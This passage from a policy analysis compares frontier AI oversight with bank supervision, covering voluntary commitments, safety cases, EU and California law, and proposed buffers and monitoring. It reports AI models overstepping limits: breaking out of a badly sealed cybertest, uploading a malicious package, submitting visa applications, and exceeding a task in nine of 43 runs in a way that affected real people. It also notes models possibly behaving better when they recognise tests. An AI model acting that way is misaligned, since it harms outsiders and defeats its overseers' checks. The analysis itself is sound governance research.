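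The timetable has a similar weakness. The companies agreed to form their internal teams and hire auditors by December 31, and to have minimum standards for their controls by January 31, 2027. The auditors are therefore due a month before the standards, and they have no deadline for finishing their work, according to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*.

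The Accord creates no legal duties, though its text allows for turning the measures into law later. Trump called it morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves. The Biden administration had also relied on voluntary promises, from seven companies in July 2023 and eight more that September, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023). The Next Web's *Trump quietly signs a downsized AI executive order* reports that in 2026 the Trump administration replaced a draft order proposing 90 days of mandatory testing with a voluntary review 30 days before release.

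The Accord is therefore weaker than bank guidance. A bank that ignores guidance still faces an examiner, who can fall back on the statute against unsafe practices, while an AI developer that ignores the Accord mainly risks angering the government. In October the task force told developers to report incidents and warned that it would not tolerate "a failure to take responsibility" (Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). Its first action followed an incident in which, according to a State Department spokesman, an Anthropic test model had submitted visa applications (Gold (2026), in *Trump AI directive sparks questions*). Wu defended this kind of informal pressure for young industries.

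### Safety cases and risk reports

Developers have also borrowed the safety case from outside finance. It is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Britain made safety cases compulsory for offshore oil installations after a fire on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people in 1988. The operator writes the case, and a regulator must accept it before the installation can run.

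In *Managing frontier AI risk*, OpenAI (2026) introduced safety cases for its models. The company now requires a review before a model moves from research to staff use and another before release, but no regulator has to accept the safety case.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) has a similar form. The section on models that might act against the company's wishes consists of eight numbered claims, for example that severe hidden misalignment across all of a model's behaviour is very unlikely. A list of limitations follows, including the possibility that models recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes. This format lets outsiders dispute a particular claim. Bank examination reports are confidential, so AI developers are more open than banks in this respect.

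### Binding law in Europe and California

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in June 2024, requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, test them against attackers and report serious incidents (Mehta 2026, *Macro-Prudential AI Governance*). A code of practice, finalised in July 2025, explains how to comply and lists loss of control among the risks that developers should assess. The duties began to apply in August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce them with fines a year later. As with cloud computing, Europe backed its guidance with law. Mehta points out that systems a company builds only for its own use remain largely outside the Act.

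California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act took effect on January 1, 2026. Large developers must publish their safety frameworks, report critical safety incidents to the state and protect whistleblowers, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. But a loss of control counts as a critical incident only if it causes death or injury, or if a model deceives its developer in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe, so the 2026 break-ins probably did not qualify. The state also does not require outside audits. The Accord asks for them, but it is not binding.

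A federal law could also displace California's. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz (2026) considered a leaked draft bill from Anthropic stronger in some ways and weaker in others than the Frontier Act, a bill already before Congress. He did not think Anthropic's draft was clearly better than passing nothing, because it would override so much state law.

Officials had already recognised the main risk by November 2023, when 28 countries and the EU warned in the Bletchley Declaration of "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent". Counting from then, the response lag was seven months in the EU and almost two years in California. In federal law it is more than three years and still growing. The EU figure makes its response look faster than it was, because the EU had been working on its Act since 2021.

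### Suppliers and security: a good fit

Bank supervisors already have guidance on suppliers that fail and on breaches of computer security, and much of it would suit an AI developer. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four break-ins that happened during cybersecurity tests built by the same outside partner. In its instructions, the partner told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a set-up mistake had connected it to the open internet. In one case a model uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository.

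A developer that checked its suppliers' work, as the outsourcing guidance asks of banks, would have tested whether the simulation was really sealed.

Anthropic's search for such incidents shows how hard checking can be. It first scanned about 141,000 transcripts of model activity and found three break-ins. In August, while gathering transcripts for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, it found a set that the first scan had missed, which contained a fourth break-in, from January. It then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. Claude reviewed the 9.2 million that an initial scan flagged and found no other case as serious.

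Reading the flagged transcripts at one a minute would have taken people about 153,000 hours, or 77 working years. Using Claude was the practical choice, and it found the four known cases again. But Anthropic was relying on one of its own models to judge the others, which is not the independence that bank supervisors expect of a validator. A request from an outsider, METR, led Anthropic to the fourth case.

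### Many firms relying on one model: a partial fit

Existing guidance covers a bank's dependence on a supplier but, as the AWS outage showed, nobody has to count how many other banks depend on the same one. AI makes this problem harder to see. Customers notice at once when a data centre fails, but a model that misreads a certain kind of invoice could repeat the mistake unnoticed for months at every bank that uses it.

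Developers also share weaknesses. Mehta gives the example of a trick that gets past one company's safeguards and then works on similar systems elsewhere before any company's review can catch up. Developers may use the same training data, cloud providers or test suites. An auditor who visits only one company cannot tell how much it has in common with others.

### Models that act against their developers' intentions: a poor fit

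Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributed the incidents partly to a failure of operational security and partly to the models' motivated reasoning and willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. The company's later assessment found that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real, but found no attempt by the models to hide what they had done.

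A sealed test would have prevented the four break-ins, so they are weak evidence of a new kind of risk. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes a separate case that is stronger evidence. In a test, Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body, asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network and deliberately gave it internet access. In nine of 43 runs (21%), the model went beyond the task in ways that affected real people and organisations.

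The institute no longer gives models internet access by default in such tests, so better containment would have helped here too. But an AI agent that books travel or pays suppliers has to reach the outside world, so its developer cannot rely on isolation and must be able to trust what the agent does.

Model risk guidance deals with wrong estimates, which were not the cause of Mythos 5's failure. A closer match among existing risk categories is the dishonest employee, whom supervisors treat as an operational risk. The trader who ruined Barings also acted against his employer's intentions, and controls that could have stopped him would help with AI too. The OCC took this approach in its November framework when it told examiners to keep AI within existing risk categories.

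The comparison fails in other ways. A bank can deter a trader, but not a model, with the threat of prison. If one trader is dishonest, the rest probably are not, whereas thousands of copies of a model may share the same fault. A model may also behave better when it recognises a test, which makes a good result hard to interpret.

*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) shows how little an outsider can currently establish. The three METR staff worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and called their review relatively lightweight. Anthropic could veto or redact the review, though it made no redactions. METR's best guess was that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment was indeed low, mainly because the models' abilities were limited and less because of the company's safeguards or training.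 METR called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

METR's reasoning matters more than its verdict. If a system is safe mainly because it cannot yet do great harm, the argument for its safety weakens with each more capable version. A bank supervisor would not accept a trader's current inability to hide losses as a control.

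### Systems that pass their checks separately

Banks are beginning to run AI agents in groups, but they still mostly test each one separately. A group can produce a harmful result even when every agent in it passes its own test.

In *Compliant with Local Controls, Collectively Discriminatory* (2026), De la Chica Rodríguez, Vera Díaz and Delgado Romero of the Spanish bank Santander found an example by simulating lending with 200 credit components and two groups of equally creditworthy applicants, one of which had thin credit records. Each component lowered an applicant's score when its estimate was uncertain. Suppose everyone's true score is 0.5 and a component subtracts 0.3 times the uncertainty. An average applicant with a full record and an uncertainty of 0.30 scores 0.41, while one with a thin record and an uncertainty of 0.65 scores about 0.31. With a cut-off of 0.35, only the first gets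 a loan.

Each component passed its own check, which tested only whether it treated equal scores equally. But the gap between the groups' approval rates grew from 5 to 41 percentage points as the components became more cautious in response to shared data on losses. When the researchers added a monitor that tracked the overall gap and constrained the worst components, the gap stayed at about 5 points.

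The simulation is limited evidence about groups of agents, because a single component could produce the same kind of gap. The fault lay partly in a badly chosen check, and a fair-lending examiner who compared approval rates would have found the gap. The monitor also had perfect information, which no real bank has. The result supports only the modest conclusion that supervisors should check the outcome as well as each part.

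### What the three views predict

| View | Prediction for frontier AI | Evidence that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Extend existing guidance first | Most harm comes from companies that neglected known controls, and later laws mostly repeat the Accord | A serious incident at a company whose controls a competent auditor had recently passed |
| Extension delays recognition | Auditors look for familiar security faults, and legislators treat the audits as a reason to wait | Auditors expose misaligned behaviour that companies had missed, or Congress soon turns the Accord into law |
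| Law and politics set the pace | No binding federal rule until there is a visible disaster or the industry wants one | Congress passes a strict law over the industry's objections before any large loss |

The four break-ins fit the view that regulators should extend guidance first, since an ordinary precaution would have stopped them, but the British test fits it less well.

The companies' first promise under the Accord is to monitor alignment, so critics of extending old guidance cannot say that borrowed controls have hidden the main risk. Their stronger argument is that the promise may replace a law. In 1994 the OCC's adviser used guidance as an argument against a law on derivatives, and a senator could use the Accord's auditors in the same way in 2027.

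The retreat from mandatory testing in 2026 is good evidence that politics determines how quickly Washington acts. The EU and California, like the EU's cloud law, are evidence against the cruder idea that governments act only after a disaster. Anthropic's draft bill suggests another route to a federal law, in which an industry helps write its own rules, as happened with the GENIUS Act.

### Where the comparison with finance may fail

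A large bank has examiners on site all year and cannot send them away. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, cited bank supervision as a precedent when he proposed that AI companies give outside evaluators such as METR ongoing access like an employee's. Anthropic immediately committed to doing this. SE Gyges (2026) objects in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is too small and too close to the company, and that Anthropic can withdraw whatever authority it grants. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and it works from a research centre that also hosts some AI company employees.

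The objection about authority is hard to answer, but access without authority may still be useful. Anthropic shared extensive non-public data for METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR again agreed that catastrophic risk was low, but thought Anthropic's models had plausibly already crossed an early-warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. The two reviews covered different subjects, so it is unclear how much of the sharper finding came from better access.

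AI also changes faster than the technologies in the financial cases. If a developer releases a model every three months, an auditor who reports once a year will review only one in four models at release. At that pace, a delay as long as the SEC's 25 years over exchange computers would span 100 releases.

Exchanges and central banks can also undo some financial disasters. Exchanges cancelled the most extreme trades of the Flash Crash the same evening, and the Federal Reserve rescued AIG with a loan within a day. If thieves copied a powerful model, or a model copied itself to outside computers, nobody could reliably undo it. Mehta similarly notes that AI has no lender of last resort.

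AI governance has had earlier warning than financial supervision usually did. In the financial cases, officials usually described the gap in oversight after firms had come to depend on the technology. Governments named the problem of controlling AI in 2023, when models could do far less by themselves, and some of the clearest warnings now come from the developers. But early warning helps only if governments act on it. GAO identified the unsupervised derivatives dealers fourteen years before AIG failed, and Congress did not act on the finding.

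### Borrowing buffers and early warning

After 2008, regulators added system-wide tools to the supervision of individual banks. One is an extra layer of capital that regulators can require when lending grows unusually fast. A bank with $100 billion in risk-weighted assets might have to hold another $2.5 billion of its owners' money, which can absorb losses if the lending boom ends badly.

Mehta proposes an equivalent for the AI systems that developers use internally. A company would score each model by multiplying its effective training compute by its autonomy and its reach, the last two rated from 0 to 1. A model with 100 units of compute, an autonomy of 0.5 and a reach of 0.1 would score 5. If the company connected the model to many more systems, raising its reach to 0.6, the score would increase to 30, and the company would have to test more or deploy more slowly. Requirements would also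 tighten when the whole industry was advancing quickly.

Another measure counts hours of adversarial testing, weighted by the testers' independence and access. With Mehta's illustrative weights, 1,000 hours by fully independent testers who can use only the public product count as 200, while 300 hours by the same testers with access to the model's internals count as 300. This would reward companies for giving independent testers more access, which METR's October review suggests they need to do.

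But the score depends on a company knowing what its model can reach. In Anthropic's four break-ins, the testers believed the models had no internet access, so they would have scored reach near zero. Mehta's proposed minimum for very capable models would help, but someone would have to guess the right level. Companies could also choose assumptions that lower their scores, as banks did when they calculated their own risk weights. Basel responded by setting a floor at 72.5% of the figure that a standard method gives, but AI has no standard method yet.

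The deeper difficulty is that capital covers losses after they happen, while extra testing only makes a loss less likely, so calling testing a buffer overstates the protection it gives. Mehta concedes much of this, accepting that AI capability is harder to audit than capital and presenting his metrics as instruments to test in a pilot.

The early-warning half of his proposal is better supported. Companies, researchers and government testers would send structured reports to one coordinator, which would look for patterns across developers and pass them to teams that could respond. This resembles the central record of dealers' exposures that GAO wanted in 1994, and the EU's registers of technology suppliers. *The Agentic Regulator* (Kurshan, Balch and Byrd, 2025) proposes a version for finance in which regulators' own software monitors anonymised data from many firms.

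It is still uncertain whether such monitoring gives useful warning. In another simulation, de la Chica Rodríguez and colleagues found that a monitor that flagged any departure from a group's expected behaviour raised the alarm a median of 65 steps before a violation became visible, while one that flagged only forbidden actions gave 12 steps of warning. But the researchers had designed the drift to begin with harmless changes, and there would be less warning if a model went wrong suddenly.

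A US coordinator would also need legal power. Mehta suggests two offices in the Commerce Department, but neither can punish companies or require them to report incidents. He would start with a voluntary pilot that later becomes law. He also warns that a government could misuse a safety database to pressure developers, and would require Congress to renew the scheme periodically.

### Conditional expectations

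Five selected cases cannot support a forecast. Even if a pattern had appeared in all five and they were a random sample, the true rate could still be as low as 55%, since 0.55^5 is about 0.05. This sample is worse than random because it leans towards technologies that went wrong, repeatedly involves the same few US agencies, and includes several later responses shaped by the 2008 crisis. All five cases come from finance, whose regulators began with far more power than anyone has over AI developers. The record can still suggest what to expect under particular conditions.

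Existing controls should be able to prevent most of the damage from a leak, a theft or a poorly isolated test at an AI developer, provided that somebody checks those controls and can require repairs. Barings, Knight and Capital One all had warnings or controls that they failed to use.

Audits of single companies will probably miss a harm that spreads between companies. To find it, investigators will need data from several companies, as the SEC and the CFTC did after the Flash Crash. The Accord does not provide for anyone to collect this data.

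An agency that already has the power to act can issue a binding rule soon after a frightening incident. The SEC approved trading pauses five weeks after the Flash Crash. The wait is likely to be much longer when Congress must first grant the power, even after a disaster. Congress passed Dodd-Frank 22 months after the rescue of AIG, and the agencies needed years more to write the rules. No federal agency can now examine a frontier developer and order it to stop, so the response to a serious incident in the near future would probably have to wait for Congress.
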